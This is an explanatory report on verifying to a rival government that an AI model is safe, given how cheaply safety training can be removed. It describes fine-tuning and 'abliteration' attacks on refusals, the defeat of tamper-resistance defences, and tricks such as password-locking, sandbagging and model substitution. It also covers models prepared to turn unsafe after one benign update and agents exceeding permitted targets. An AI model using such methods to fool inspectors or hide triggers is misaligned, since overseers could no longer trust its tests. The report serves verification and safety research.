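# Proving to a rival government that an AI model is safe when its alignment can be changed later

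## What a rival government would need to know about a model

In arms control, verification means checking that another state keeps its promises. Researchers have begun to work out how states might do this for artificial intelligence. One question is whether a country that has an AI model can show a rival government that the model has no goals that threaten the rival. The owner here is the developer that holds the model, or a government able to direct that developer. The inspector checks the owner's claims on the rival's behalf. The main difficulty is that the training that shapes a model's conduct comes late in its development, and whoever holds the model can repeat that training. An inspector may therefore reach a correct finding about a model that the owner alters a week later.

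### Why a rival would ask

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a scenario in which the United States acquires AI that can outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks well before anyone else does. Other governments might then fear that the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could permanently get its way on every front. It could then threaten the survival of other states, for example through new weapons or crippling cyberattacks.

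Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, because its holder would first have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike to a bearable level. But a rival that believes its existence as a state is at stake may attack while it still can, even at some risk of nuclear war. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes escalating sabotage, from cyberattacks and the poisoning of models to the destruction of data centres. Experts disagree widely about how likely preventive conflict is.

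Leaving the model in private hands would not reassure a rival government, because governments buy from companies and rivals may think the two are closer than they are. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research that Patell and Guest quote.

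The same fear determines how much proof a rival needs. A rival may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the other side will get one, and whether the other side would use it. Given these doubts, it does not need to be certain about a model, only confident enough to consider preventive war the worse option, and perhaps only for as long as it expects to lag behind.

### How developers make a large model

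A large AI model is a network of simple processing units, and the strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights. During training, the model produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far it is from the target and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. A computer can store and transmit the finished weights like any other data. Anyone who has them can copy the model, run it on suitable chips, and train it further.

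The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers usually train a model. They start with pretraining, in which they expose the model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it gives the model most of its knowledge. A leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text on almost any subject but has had little training in how to respond to requests.

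Post-training comes next and uses much less computing power. One method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on a smaller set of examples, such as well-written answers to typical questions. Another is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge the model's answers, a second model usually learns to predict those judgments, and further training adjusts the first model's weights to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. Developers use RLHF to make models follow instructions and decline certain requests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational alignment technique of all the leading laboratories, but adds that developers or others can remove the safety training relatively easily by fine-tuning the model again or deleting selected neurons.

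Developers alternate between such training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, and they often keep fine-tuning after release to correct faults and keep the model current. Deployed models therefore change routinely, so an inspector who finds that the weights differ from last month's can't infer bad faith from that alone.

### Capability mostly comes before conduct

Much of what makes a model dangerous to a rival is in the weights before anyone trains it to behave. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to measure this. They ask how short a computer program can be and still reach a given score on a task, if the program may use the model's weights:

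C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

If a short program with access to a model's weights is enough to reach a target score on a task, the model already contains most of what the task requires. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without modification. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. This ability came from pretraining. The best score obtained from a smaller model with random weights was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% from the same model after pretraining.

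These tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, on open models of modest size. None of them tested a disposition, such as refusing to help with an attack. If a small amount of information can redirect a model's skills, it can plausibly redirect its conduct too, but that inference needs its own evidence.

Recent practice has blurred the order of the stages. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Researchers disagree about whether this training creates abilities or only brings out existing ones. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strong claim that pretraining sets a ceiling that no later training can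 pass. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) gives that claim some support. Yang compared 20 released models with the versions they started from and found that reinforcement learning mostly helped them finish within a length limit and get the answer right more consistently. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts accounted for at most 2.1 percentage points of the improvement. But 18 of the 20 models were small, and all 20 started from models that already reasoned at length. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) considers the evidence in the literature mixed and argues that the question has no general answer, because the result depends on which component skills the base model already has.

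The dispute has limited importance for an inspector because, on either view, an owner can change a model's conduct and keep most of its capability. One round of post-training can also alter skill and conduct together, so the model has no separate "alignment" layer that an inspector could examine, approve and seal.

### Obedience is not harmlessness

People use "aligned" to mean either that a model does what its owner wants or that it has no goals harmful to the owner's rival. The rival cares about the second meaning, and a model can be aligned in one sense but not the other.

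Proof that a model faithfully follows its owner's instructions could alarm a rival government, unless the rival also trusted whoever gives the instructions. Suppose a government orders its model to break into the control systems of a foreign power grid and shut the grid down. A model perfectly aligned with its owner would carry out the order, and the owner's engineers would count that as a success. Each improvement in the model's obedience makes it a better weapon. The foreign government would worry less about a model that sometimes refused or misread the order.

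A model that refuses this class of order, whoever gives it, would reassure the rival. Patell and Guest describe the guarantee as one that holds even if the operator asks for the harmful act. No one can yet provide this guarantee, because making models refuse reliably is an unsolved technical problem. Users regularly coax models into doing things that the developers tried to rule out.

But a disobedient model does not generally reassure a rival. Barnett and Scher, who expect near-term superintelligent AI to escape human control by default, regard that outcome as a danger to every country. The rival therefore shares the owner's interest in preventing accidents but disagrees with it about whether the model should follow deliberate orders. Patell and Guest note that many researchers regard the ability to modify a system's goals as a precondition for reducing accident risk. If the model kept refusing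 to attack the foreign grid despite every attempt by the owner to train the refusal away, the rival would be safer from a deliberate attack, but the owner could no longer correct the model if something else went wrong.

### Five claims

Patell and Guest say that before a rival could rely on such a guarantee, it would have to believe that the highly capable systems it knows about lack the capability or the propensity to threaten its survival, and that no other such systems exist. They add in a footnote that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo RLHF, so the United States might also have to show that nobody has changed the model since.

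The claim about known systems combines several problems that call for different evidence. For ease of explanation, they are split into five below, more finely than in Patell and Guest. The split covers propensity, not the alternative of removing dangerous capabilities. An owner would have to remove those capabilities deliberately, because they may emerge as a by-product of general progress.

| Claim | What the owner asserts | How the grid attack can still happen if the claim is false |
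|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The model presented acts acceptably in the inspector's tests | The model plans the attack on request |
| Goal | The model presented has no hidden goal or trigger that would make it act otherwise | The model refuses in every test and complies when the order contains a secret phrase |
| Identity | The model presented is the model in use | The inspector examines a harmless model while the army runs another |
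| Stability | The owner will not change the model after inspection in a way that matters | The owner trains the refusals away once the inspector has left |
| Completeness | The owner has no other capable model or version that it did not present | The inspected model stays harmless and a second one, in an undeclared data centre, does the work |

Barnett and Scher list several of these tricks as obstacles to any test of another party's model. Developers can make a model underperform on purpose, "password-lock" it so that it helps insiders more than outsiders, or hand over a weaker version for examination. They also list, as an open research question, how a developer could guarantee that the model it deploys is the one that evaluators tested. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) makes the authenticity of model evaluations a separate goal of verification,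 on the assumption that well-resourced states will try to cheat.

Identity and completeness overlap, since a substituted model is also an undisclosed one, but they require different searches. To establish identity, an inspector has to match one set of weights to the machines that run it, while completeness requires searching a whole country for chips and stored files. The pretrained base model is already capable, and its owner may well keep a copy from before it was trained to refuse harmful requests, in which case a certificate for the finished model provides little assurance.

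The proof needs all five claims to hold, so doubts about them compound. An inspector who is 90% confident of each claim, given that the others hold, is only 59% confident of the whole (0.9 to the fifth power). If confidence in stability is 30%, perfect evidence for the other four claims still leaves the total at 30%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why better testing alone cannot make the proof convincing.

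Even if all the claims are true, they leave some risks uncovered. A model that refuses to attack the grid may still help with ordinary research, and Patell and Guest point out that the owner could use the resulting inventions against the rival without using the model. The model may also help build a successor that does not refuse. The behaviour claim covers only what was tested, and the completeness claim holds only as of a particular date.

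Patell and Guest take their two beliefs from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues from the research institute RAND. The paper divides verification into declared and undeclared uses of computing. For declared uses, inspectors would confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the owner says, which bears on identity, and that the models have the required properties, which covers behaviour and goals. For undeclared uses, inspectors would account for the work of known data centres and look for hidden ones, which covers most of completeness.

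That scheme has no separate heading for stability. An inspector could repeat the identity check to see whether the weights had changed, but this would reveal only changes made before the check. The footnote in Patell and Guest also covers only changes already made. A rival deciding whether to strike first needs to know whether the model will change in the months ahead. The owner can only promise that it won't, and back the promise with whatever would deter or prevent the owner from breaking it.

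Inspectors could also miss changes that require few chips. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, partly so that inspectors need not intrude on smaller activities. Pretraining a frontier model easily meets that threshold, as does running a model on a large scale. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals could fall below it, and inspectors could then not notice the change until the owner ran the altered model on many chips.

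## How cheaply alignment can be added or removed

One person with rented chips can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals. Most published measurements come from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. An owner has the same access to its own unpublished models, plus the original training data and a specialist staff, so realigning a model of similar size should cost the owner no more than it costs outsiders.

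### Measured costs

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) undid the safety training of Meta's then-largest chat model for less than $200, using a single graphics processor. The model then refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two test sets and kept its general abilities.

A year later, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) suppressed refusals without any further training in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In all 13 open chat models they studied, which had up to 72 billion weights, refusal depended on one pattern in the model's internal activity, and erasing it did little damage to other skills. Hobbyists now call this kind of edit "abliteration" and share the altered models online. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary on how terrorists might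 misuse AI, describes such models as having almost no guardrails.

Newer models have not been much more expensive to alter. In April 2026, researchers from several institutions published a safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model. According to Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, a technology site's account of the work, an expert spent under $500 on computing and about ten hours altering the model. Its refusals on standard tests of harmful requests fell from 100% to 5%, and it seemed to keep nearly all of its capabilities. The refusal rate measures only whether the model is willing to answer, not whether its answers would work. The tests also consisted of requests for information, which are quite different from orders to carry out a long attack on a foreign power grid.

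Adding dangerous skills the same way appears to be harder. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cyberattacks. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that was under the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capability. They used OpenAI's own training tools, which the company describes as field-leading in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The result covers only one model and two subjects, but it fits the evidence that most skill comes from earlier training. A rival therefore has more reason to fear that a capable model's behavior will be changed quickly than that a weak model will quickly become capable.

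### Why the bills are small

A standard approximation gives the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model:

compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

A parameter is a weight, and a token is a fragment of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to produce an output, then about four more per weight to calculate how to change it. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, so for those models the formula counts only these active parameters.

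Suppose a model has 50 billion active parameters. Pretraining it on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 10 million tokens takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, one two-millionth as many. On one chip performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the fine-tuning would take about two hours and the pretraining about 475 years.

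The example leaves out most of the labor of realignment, including collecting training examples, testing the result and repeating failed runs. The formula also ignores memory. A computer must load every weight, including the inactive ones, so a large model needs several chips even for a short run. Reinforcement learning takes more computation than the formula estimates, because the model has to generate many answers before each adjustment, and developers now spend far more on that stage than they used to. Even if all of this multiplied the cost of the small run by a thousand, pretraining would still cost 2,000 times as much.

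### A Chinese model retrained in America

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. When asked about subjects that China censors, R1 tended to refuse or give the official position. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 and released the result on 18 February 2025, according to Artificial Analysis' *R1 1776*. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, gives the purpose as removing Chinese Communist Party censorship.

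The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and gathered 40,000 user prompts in several languages. Perplexity did not disclose where its replacement answers came from. R1 has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for each token. If each prompt and its answer together came to 1,000 tokens and Perplexity trained on them once, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations. The length is a guess, but the estimate is in the same range as the fine-tuning example.

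Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and found its mathematics and reasoning on a par with the original's. An outside study, *R1dacted* (2025), sent Perplexity's online service 10,030 prompts that the original R1 had censored, and none of the replies showed R1's patterns of censorship. Two AI judges in the same study checked the replies for factual accuracy and passed only 42% and 38% of them, so the model had become more willing to answer without becoming reliable on these subjects.

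*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) compared the full-precision weights of a 70-billion-parameter version with an 8-bit copy, which stores each weight in less memory. The 8-bit copy refused ten clusters of topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and the full-precision copy refused none of them. Perplexity's online service also censored topics, and an engineer there confirmed that it ran the compressed version. This seems to contradict *R1dacted*, but the studies used different prompts and may have tested different versions of the model, so it is hard to say which better describes what customers got. Still, a routine step to save memory apparently restored censorship that the retraining had removed, with no further training.

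CAISI, a testing centre within the US government, already measures this sort of leaning by scoring how often Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model in the Kimi series, did so about 26% of the time in Chinese and 7% of the time in English. An updated R1 had a similar rate in Chinese.

Perplexity's R1 1776 changed how R1 handles political speech, which is very different from making a model willing to attack. Perplexity describes its version as unbiased, though a Chinese official could fairly describe it as retrained to American preferences. Any assurance that R1 would follow Chinese content rules applied only to copies that nobody had retrained, and a retrained copy was in public use less than a month after R1's release.

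### Removing safety and restoring it

An owner or a cautious buyer may also want to make an altered model safe again. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues compared six training methods for removing and restoring safety in four open models with seven to nine billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on up to 390 harmful questions, then tried to restore its safety with published sets of preferred and rejected answers. After each stage, they asked the model 1,900 other unsafe questions and counted the answers that a majority of three AI judges classified as unsafe.

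LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, needed the least data. With 13 examples, it sharply increased unsafe answers in every model except Google's Gemma 2. ORPO, which uses pairs of answers to train the model to imitate one and avoid the other, removed the most safety overall and was the only effective method on Gemma 2. Across the four models, the average score on general benchmarks fell from 74.66 to 73.61 after ORPO and to 68.50 after LoRA, apparently because the LoRA-trained models followed instructions less well.

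The best method for restoring safety was DPO, which also uses pairs of answers but adjusts only how likely one is relative to the other. Its success depended heavily on the method that had done the damage, as these results for Meta's Llama 3.1 show:

| Safety removed with | Restored with | Change in unsafe answers (percentage points) | Change in general benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | LoRA | −31 | +1.60 |
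| LoRA | DPO | 0 | −11.85 |
| ORPO | LoRA | −34 | −3.45 |
| ORPO | DPO | −76 | −8.74 |

DPO repaired most of the damage from ORPO but none from LoRA, and both times it considerably reduced the model's general ability. Zhang and colleagues think removing alignment differs from restoring it because of the data. Refusals follow a fixed template, which gives an attacker a clear target. Safe answers vary widely, so a method that imitates them tends to learn their wording, while what DPO learns from comparing answers carries over better to new questions.

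Extra safety training sometimes did harm. Most methods had failed to corrupt Gemma 2, but when the researchers gave those copies more safety training, the share of unsafe answers rose by as much as 40 percentage points. They also took Llama 3.1 through five rounds of removal and restoration. Each attack and each repair worked slightly less well than the one before, and general ability declined modestly. The study did not cover RLHF, closed models or models near frontier size, so its ranking of methods may not hold for the models a rival government would worry about.

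Repairing a model's alignment is hard for people who receive the model without knowing its history. A rival could not ask for a round of safety training before deployment and assume that it had reset the model. An owner that kept the safe version can load the old file instead.

### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a little training can undo so much alignment because models are elastic, meaning that an aligned model disturbed by further training tends to move back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining.

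Their argument treats a model as a compressed version of all its training data. The model has limited room, so it does best overall by fitting the largest dataset well and sacrificing the smaller ones. Let γ₁ measure how poorly the model fits the pretraining data and γ₂ how poorly it fits the alignment data. Let l be the amount of new, disturbing data relative to the alignment data. For small disturbances, Ji and colleagues derive

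dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data

The symbol Θ means that the two sides grow in proportion. If the pretraining data is 100,000 times larger than the alignment data, new data erodes the alignment on the order of 100,000 times faster than it erodes the pretraining. The paper's analogy is two springs joined end to end. The same pull acts on both, but nearly all the stretching happens in the weak spring, which represents the alignment.

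They tested two predictions. The first, called resistance, is that a model is easier to train back towards its starting point than further away from it. They saved three snapshots of a model during fine-tuning, then trained later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones. Training back produced a lower training error in all 27 comparisons, although in one the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721.

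The other prediction, rebound, is more surprising. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of good conduct, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of bad conduct. Models that had seen more good examples started out better behaved but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (the range tested was 0.5 to 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining. If that trend continued to frontier scale, the most capable models would also have the least stable alignment, but no one has shown that it does. The derivation assumes a particular statistical shape for the data, and Ji and colleagues did not follow a model through all of pretraining and alignment.

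*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account by identifying the most damaging examples as those where the new training target differs most from what the aligned model would have predicted. The choice of data therefore matters as well as the amount. Gemma 2 had some of the strongest safeguards in Zhang's comparison and was the hardest model to corrupt, although a simple reading of rebound would predict that stronger safeguards make a model easier to corrupt. The two findings can both be true because Ji and colleagues compared different amounts of alignment within the same model, while Zhang compared different models.

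The behaviour a model falls back to matters to a rival. Elasticity alone would make a model less likely to refuse orders, whoever gives them, which is enough for the grid attack. It would not make the model secretly hostile to the rival, because pretraining doesn't usually give a model hostile aims towards a particular country. Ordinary updates could also make a model less likely to refuse, even if nobody intended it.

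### Attempts to make alignment last

If pretraining determines the behavior a model settles into, developers could try to build in safety then. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data, though they note that this is expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered dangerous biology out of the training text for models with 6.9 billion weights. They reported that the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Other researchers instead modify the finished weights so that later training becomes slow or ruins the model. Both approaches aim at tamper resistance, meaning safeguards that survive even when an attacker holds the weights.

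Independent tests have been hard on these methods. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked ten of them with ordinary fine-tuning, varying only the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. They counted the steps until a model answered more than 60% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. All ten methods eventually gave way. At the highest learning rate, an unprotected Llama model took 10 steps, a model protected by a method called TAR about 66, and the *Deep Ignorance* model about 126. (Step counts from different attacks aren't comparable, so this does not directly refute the figure of 10,000.)

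Rosati and colleagues also built a defence, SpecDef. When strong enough, it made fine-tuning break the model at every learning rate they tried, and it barely affected normal performance. They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can weaken it by making the model larger. If M is the level to which the defence raises a quantity that governs how hard the model is to train, making the model about k times larger can bring that quantity down to the k-th root of M. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, it falls to 10. The proof applies to a broad class of methods that work by slowing training down, but other kinds of defence might not have this limit.

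Several of the same researchers later turned to data filtering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the amount of harmful information in a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. Two sets of weights can give identical answers and contain the same information yet respond differently to training, so any guarantee based only on information has to hold for the one that learns faster. The paper includes a mathematical example of a model that contains no information about the forbidden task and still learns it in one step.

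They then tested the released *Deep Ignorance* models. Before fine-tuning, they rearranged the weights without using any data or training and without changing any of the models' answers. After 293 updates, the rearranged filtered model scored 69.3% on the questions it was trained on, almost the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%. Without the rearrangement, the filtered model scored 58.5%. Some of the benefit of filtering survived on questions held back from training, where the rearranged filtered model scored 54% and the unfiltered one 60%. Each setting had three runs, and scores varied by several points between runs. These results make it unsafe to treat slow relearning as proof that filtering worked, though they do not show that filtering is useless.

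The reverse experiment matters more to an inspector. A different rearrangement made the unfiltered model slower to retrain than the original filtered one, so an owner could hand over a model that seemed to resist tampering, knowing it could undo the effect with almost no effort.

Filtering also addresses only part of what a rival fears, because it removes knowledge without changing the model's willingness to do harm. A developer can leave out pathogen research and still have a useful product, but an attack on a power grid uses programming and network skills that the owner wants the model to have. Clean-looking data also wouldn't prove that a model had picked up no unwanted disposition. Nexairi Mentis describes an experiment in which Dang, Xie and Younis trained one AI agent on the records of another that had a strong habit of deleting files. They used only records from safe, unrelated tasks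 and filtered out every keyword to do with deletion. In the main test, the newly trained agent's deletion rate still reached 100%, against 5% in a control group.

### Outsiders and owners

Most work on tamper resistance aims to stop an outsider who downloads a model and has a modest budget. A defence that multiplies the cost of retraining by a hundred, or that only an expert can get around, is still useful for that purpose because it will deter some people. In the first of their two papers, Rosati and colleagues exclude attackers who can afford to train a model from scratch or to distil it, which means training a new model on the old one's outputs. This excludes the model's owner, who can do both and is the party that worries a rival government.

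An owner can also remove a defence more easily than outsiders can. It knows how the defence works, and it may have a copy of the weights from before it applied the defence, in which case it has nothing to remove. If the defence only slows training, the owner can train for longer. Fine-tuning the 50-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens, the most that O'Brien and colleagues tried, would take 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 63 hours on one chip. That is less than 1/60,000 of the computation used in pretraining.

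A durable alignment method could still help a rival by making changes easier to detect. At best, it would make realignment take as much compute as training a new model, since the owner can always start again. In the worked example, instead of two hours on one chip, realignment would take about 1,900 chips running for three months, roughly the scale that Baker and colleagues designed their verification scheme to catch. No published method comes close to this, and one that did would work only if the inspector could also establish that no earlier copy of the weights survived.

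## What tests of behaviour show about a model that can still be changed

The simplest way for an inspector to check a model's behaviour is to give it tasks and see what it does. In a black-box test, the inspector sees only what goes into the model and what comes out, so the owner can keep the weights and training methods secret. A good result supports the claim about the model's behaviour, but only for the weights the owner loaded for the test.

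### How a black-box test works

Someone has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as a failure and grade the results. OpenAI did all three itself for a test it published with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 as its most capable model. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra.

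A rival government would learn little from this test, because it measures obedience rather than harmlessness. The rival would need a test in which the owner's staff give the model full authority to attack and an inspector counts how often the model refuses.

The inspector also has to know whether the model or a filter produced the refusal. Companies surround their models with filters that block some requests and answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports its main safety scores for the model without these filters, so the scores describe the model itself. An inspector who tested the finished product might be measuring a filter, which the owner can switch off without retraining the model.

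An owner that knows the questions in advance can train the model on them. OpenAI guarded against a milder form of this problem when it tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. An inspector would want to go further and keep every question secret, but it is hard to write realistic questions without inside access. In an online discussion of *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, one of the researchers expected models to be less likely to suspect a test than in similar British work, partly because the Gemini tests used Google's internal code directly, while the British team had modified outside code to look like a company's. A convincing test of a military model would probably need the army's own tools and networks, which the owner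 would have to supply and could tailor to influence the result.

A model that passes every test may still fail in some cases. If it passes 1,000 independent cases, the inspector can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of such cases (roughly three divided by the number of cases). But if the model complied 0.3% of the time, a general who asked for the grid attack 1,000 times would have about a 95% chance of getting help at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. One of OpenAI's jailbreak measures accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as passing only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts.

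The 0.3% limit also holds only for cases like those in the test, so it doesn't cover an order containing a secret phrase that the inspector never typed. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Same answers, different weights

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no black-box test, however extensive, can certify that a model's alignment will survive its next update.

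They start with a set O of forbidden pairs, each consisting of an input x and an output y that the model must not give in reply. A model f with weights θ is statically aligned if

f_θ(x) ≠ y for every pair (x, y) in O

A statically aligned model never produces a workable plan when ordered to plan the grid attack.

For alignment after an update, let V be the new training data, L the model's error on that data, and α the step size, or learning rate. One step of training produces the weights

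θ⁺ = θ − α∇L(θ; V)

The gradient, ∇L, points in the direction that increases the error fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights the opposite way. The model has post-update alignment with respect to V if it still avoids every forbidden pair after this single step, whatever the step size. This is a minimal requirement, since real updates take many steps.

According to the theorem, static alignment does not imply post-update alignment. Black-box testing also cannot distinguish a model that has post-update alignment from one that lacks it, even if the inspector can ask every possible question. Both results hold for any non-empty set of forbidden pairs and any non-empty set of update data, under mild conditions (for example, the update must correct some error). The update data can be harmless and unrelated to the forbidden behaviour.

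The reason is the one behind the rearranged models of Rosati and colleagues: different weights can produce identical outputs and still respond differently to training. A model with only two weights is enough to show how:

f(x) = w₂ · w₁ · x

Suppose model A has the weights (1, 1) and model B has (10, 0.1). Both products are 1, so both models return exactly x for every input x. Now train each of them for one step on a single example, x = 1 with the target y = 2, using the loss ½(f(x) − y)² and a step size of 0.1. Both models output 1, so both have an error of 1 − 2 = −1. The gradient for each weight is the error multiplied by the other weight, which means that each weight grows by a tenth of the other:

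A: (1 + 0.1) × (1 + 0.1) = 1.21

B: (10 + 0.01) × (0.1 + 1) ≈ 11.01

Model A moves a little way towards the target and model B goes far past it. For any two weights whose product is 1, the output after this step is 1.01 + 0.1 × (w₁² + w₂²). The output therefore depends on the sum of the squares, which no question put to the model beforehand can reveal. Whoever sets the weights can arrange any result from 1.21 upwards. To get 5, for instance, the squares must add up to 39.9. The difference between the models is smaller after a smaller step. With a step size of 0.001, they would output about 1.002 and 1.10 respectively.

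Anyone who could read the two weights would see at once that the models differ. White-box examination of a real model is much harder, because the examiner has to find such differences among billions of weights.

The example illustrates the theorem but does not prove it. The proof requires at least two hidden units, the processing units between a network's input and output. With these, one can choose weights that send the output for a particular input to any value. The proof covers one training step on the last two layers of a simplified network, and Bakman and colleagues argue that it extends to a broader class of loss functions. A second theorem shows that the number of forbidden outputs a model can hide in this way may grow in proportion to its hidden units. Both theorems establish that such models are possible, but not that anyone could build a useful one.

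### One harmless update

Bakman and colleagues tried to build models that would behave well until someone updated them. They took two open models, Meta's Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights and Mistral's model with 7 billion, and prepared an altered version of each. They then trained the ordinary and altered versions for one step on 32 harmless examples and tested them again.

One of the tests was AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful instructions. Another AI model judged each answer, and the score was the share it judged safe.

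| Data in the update | Ordinary Llama | Prepared Llama | Ordinary Mistral | Prepared Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the update) | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.948 |
| The general instructions used in preparing the model | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.809 | 0.044 |
| Other examples from the same collection | 0.973 | 0.094 | 0.851 | 0.232 |
| A different collection of instructions | 0.987 | 0.223 | 0.788 | 0.080 |
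| Grade-school mathematics | 0.975 | 0.923 | 0.786 | 0.853 |

Before the update, the prepared Mistral model scored higher than the ordinary one, so an inspector choosing between them on this test would have picked the wrong model.

The effect extended beyond harmful requests. The prepared Llama model answered 55% of a set of trivia questions correctly before the update and 6% afterwards, because it had started to give false answers. In a third test, it had withheld facts about invented authors, which stood in for private information, but after one step it revealed them all. Its general knowledge remained largely intact. The damage was smaller on two other sets of harmful questions, where safety scores fell from 0.929 to 0.543 and from 0.947 to 0.427.

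More training did not remove the effect. After 200 steps on the original examples, the prepared Llama model still scored only 0.185 on AdvBench, and after 200 steps on other examples from the same collection it scored 0.317.

However, the effect depended heavily on the choice of update. Mathematics data barely affected the prepared Llama model, and the prepared Mistral model lost about as much as an ordinary model can from mathematics training. But when Bakman and colleagues prepared a Llama model for steps ten times larger, mathematics data also raised its average harmfulness from 1.03 to 4.85 on a scale from 1 to 5. For steps ten times smaller than the original, they could not produce a model that both passed the first round of tests and failed the second.

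Bakman and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces such models. One of them wrote in a forum post, *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, that this was "not likely", though important to rule out. The experiment also falls short of the theorem because the prepared models' outputs were not exactly the same as the ordinary models', so a sufficiently thorough test might have exposed them before any update. The researchers reply that whoever prepares a model can include any known benchmark in the preparation. This argument works well against published tests but less well against secret questions, although the prepared models also passed on questions that were not used to prepare them.

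### Routine updates under a treaty

An owner that wants to realign its own model doesn't need such a trick, because ordinary fine-tuning is cheap enough. If a treaty forbade all changes, a prepared model would barely help the owner, because changing it would still break the ban.

The result matters if the treaty allows routine updates, as any workable treaty might have to. Suppose the owner may make maintenance updates as long as it shows the inspector the data. The inspector reads 32 ordinary questions and answers, finds nothing objectionable and approves them. If the owner has prepared the model, that update can remove its refusals, and the owner can call the change an accident. The inspector's earlier test was correct, and the behaviour claim was true when the owner made it, but the stability claim was false and the inspector did not discover this by reading the update data.

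The inspector could copy the model, update the copy and repeat the tests. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only tests done before the update. If the inspector applies exactly the update that the owner plans to make, with the same data and settings, the second round of tests is as informative about the new version as the first round was about the old one. In Bakman's experiment, a second round like this would have caught both prepared models.

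Testing a few sample updates and then approving whole classes of future ones is less reliable. An inspector who updated the prepared Llama model with mathematics problems would have measured a safety score of 0.923 and might have passed it. Trying many kinds of data and several step sizes would help, and a single step on a small batch takes little compute. But an owner that knew which updates the inspector would try could try to prepare a model that becomes unsafe only after a different kind. Bakman and colleagues did not test whether a large model can be made that selective. The attack's partial failure with mathematics data suggests that some selectivity arises without anyone aiming for it.

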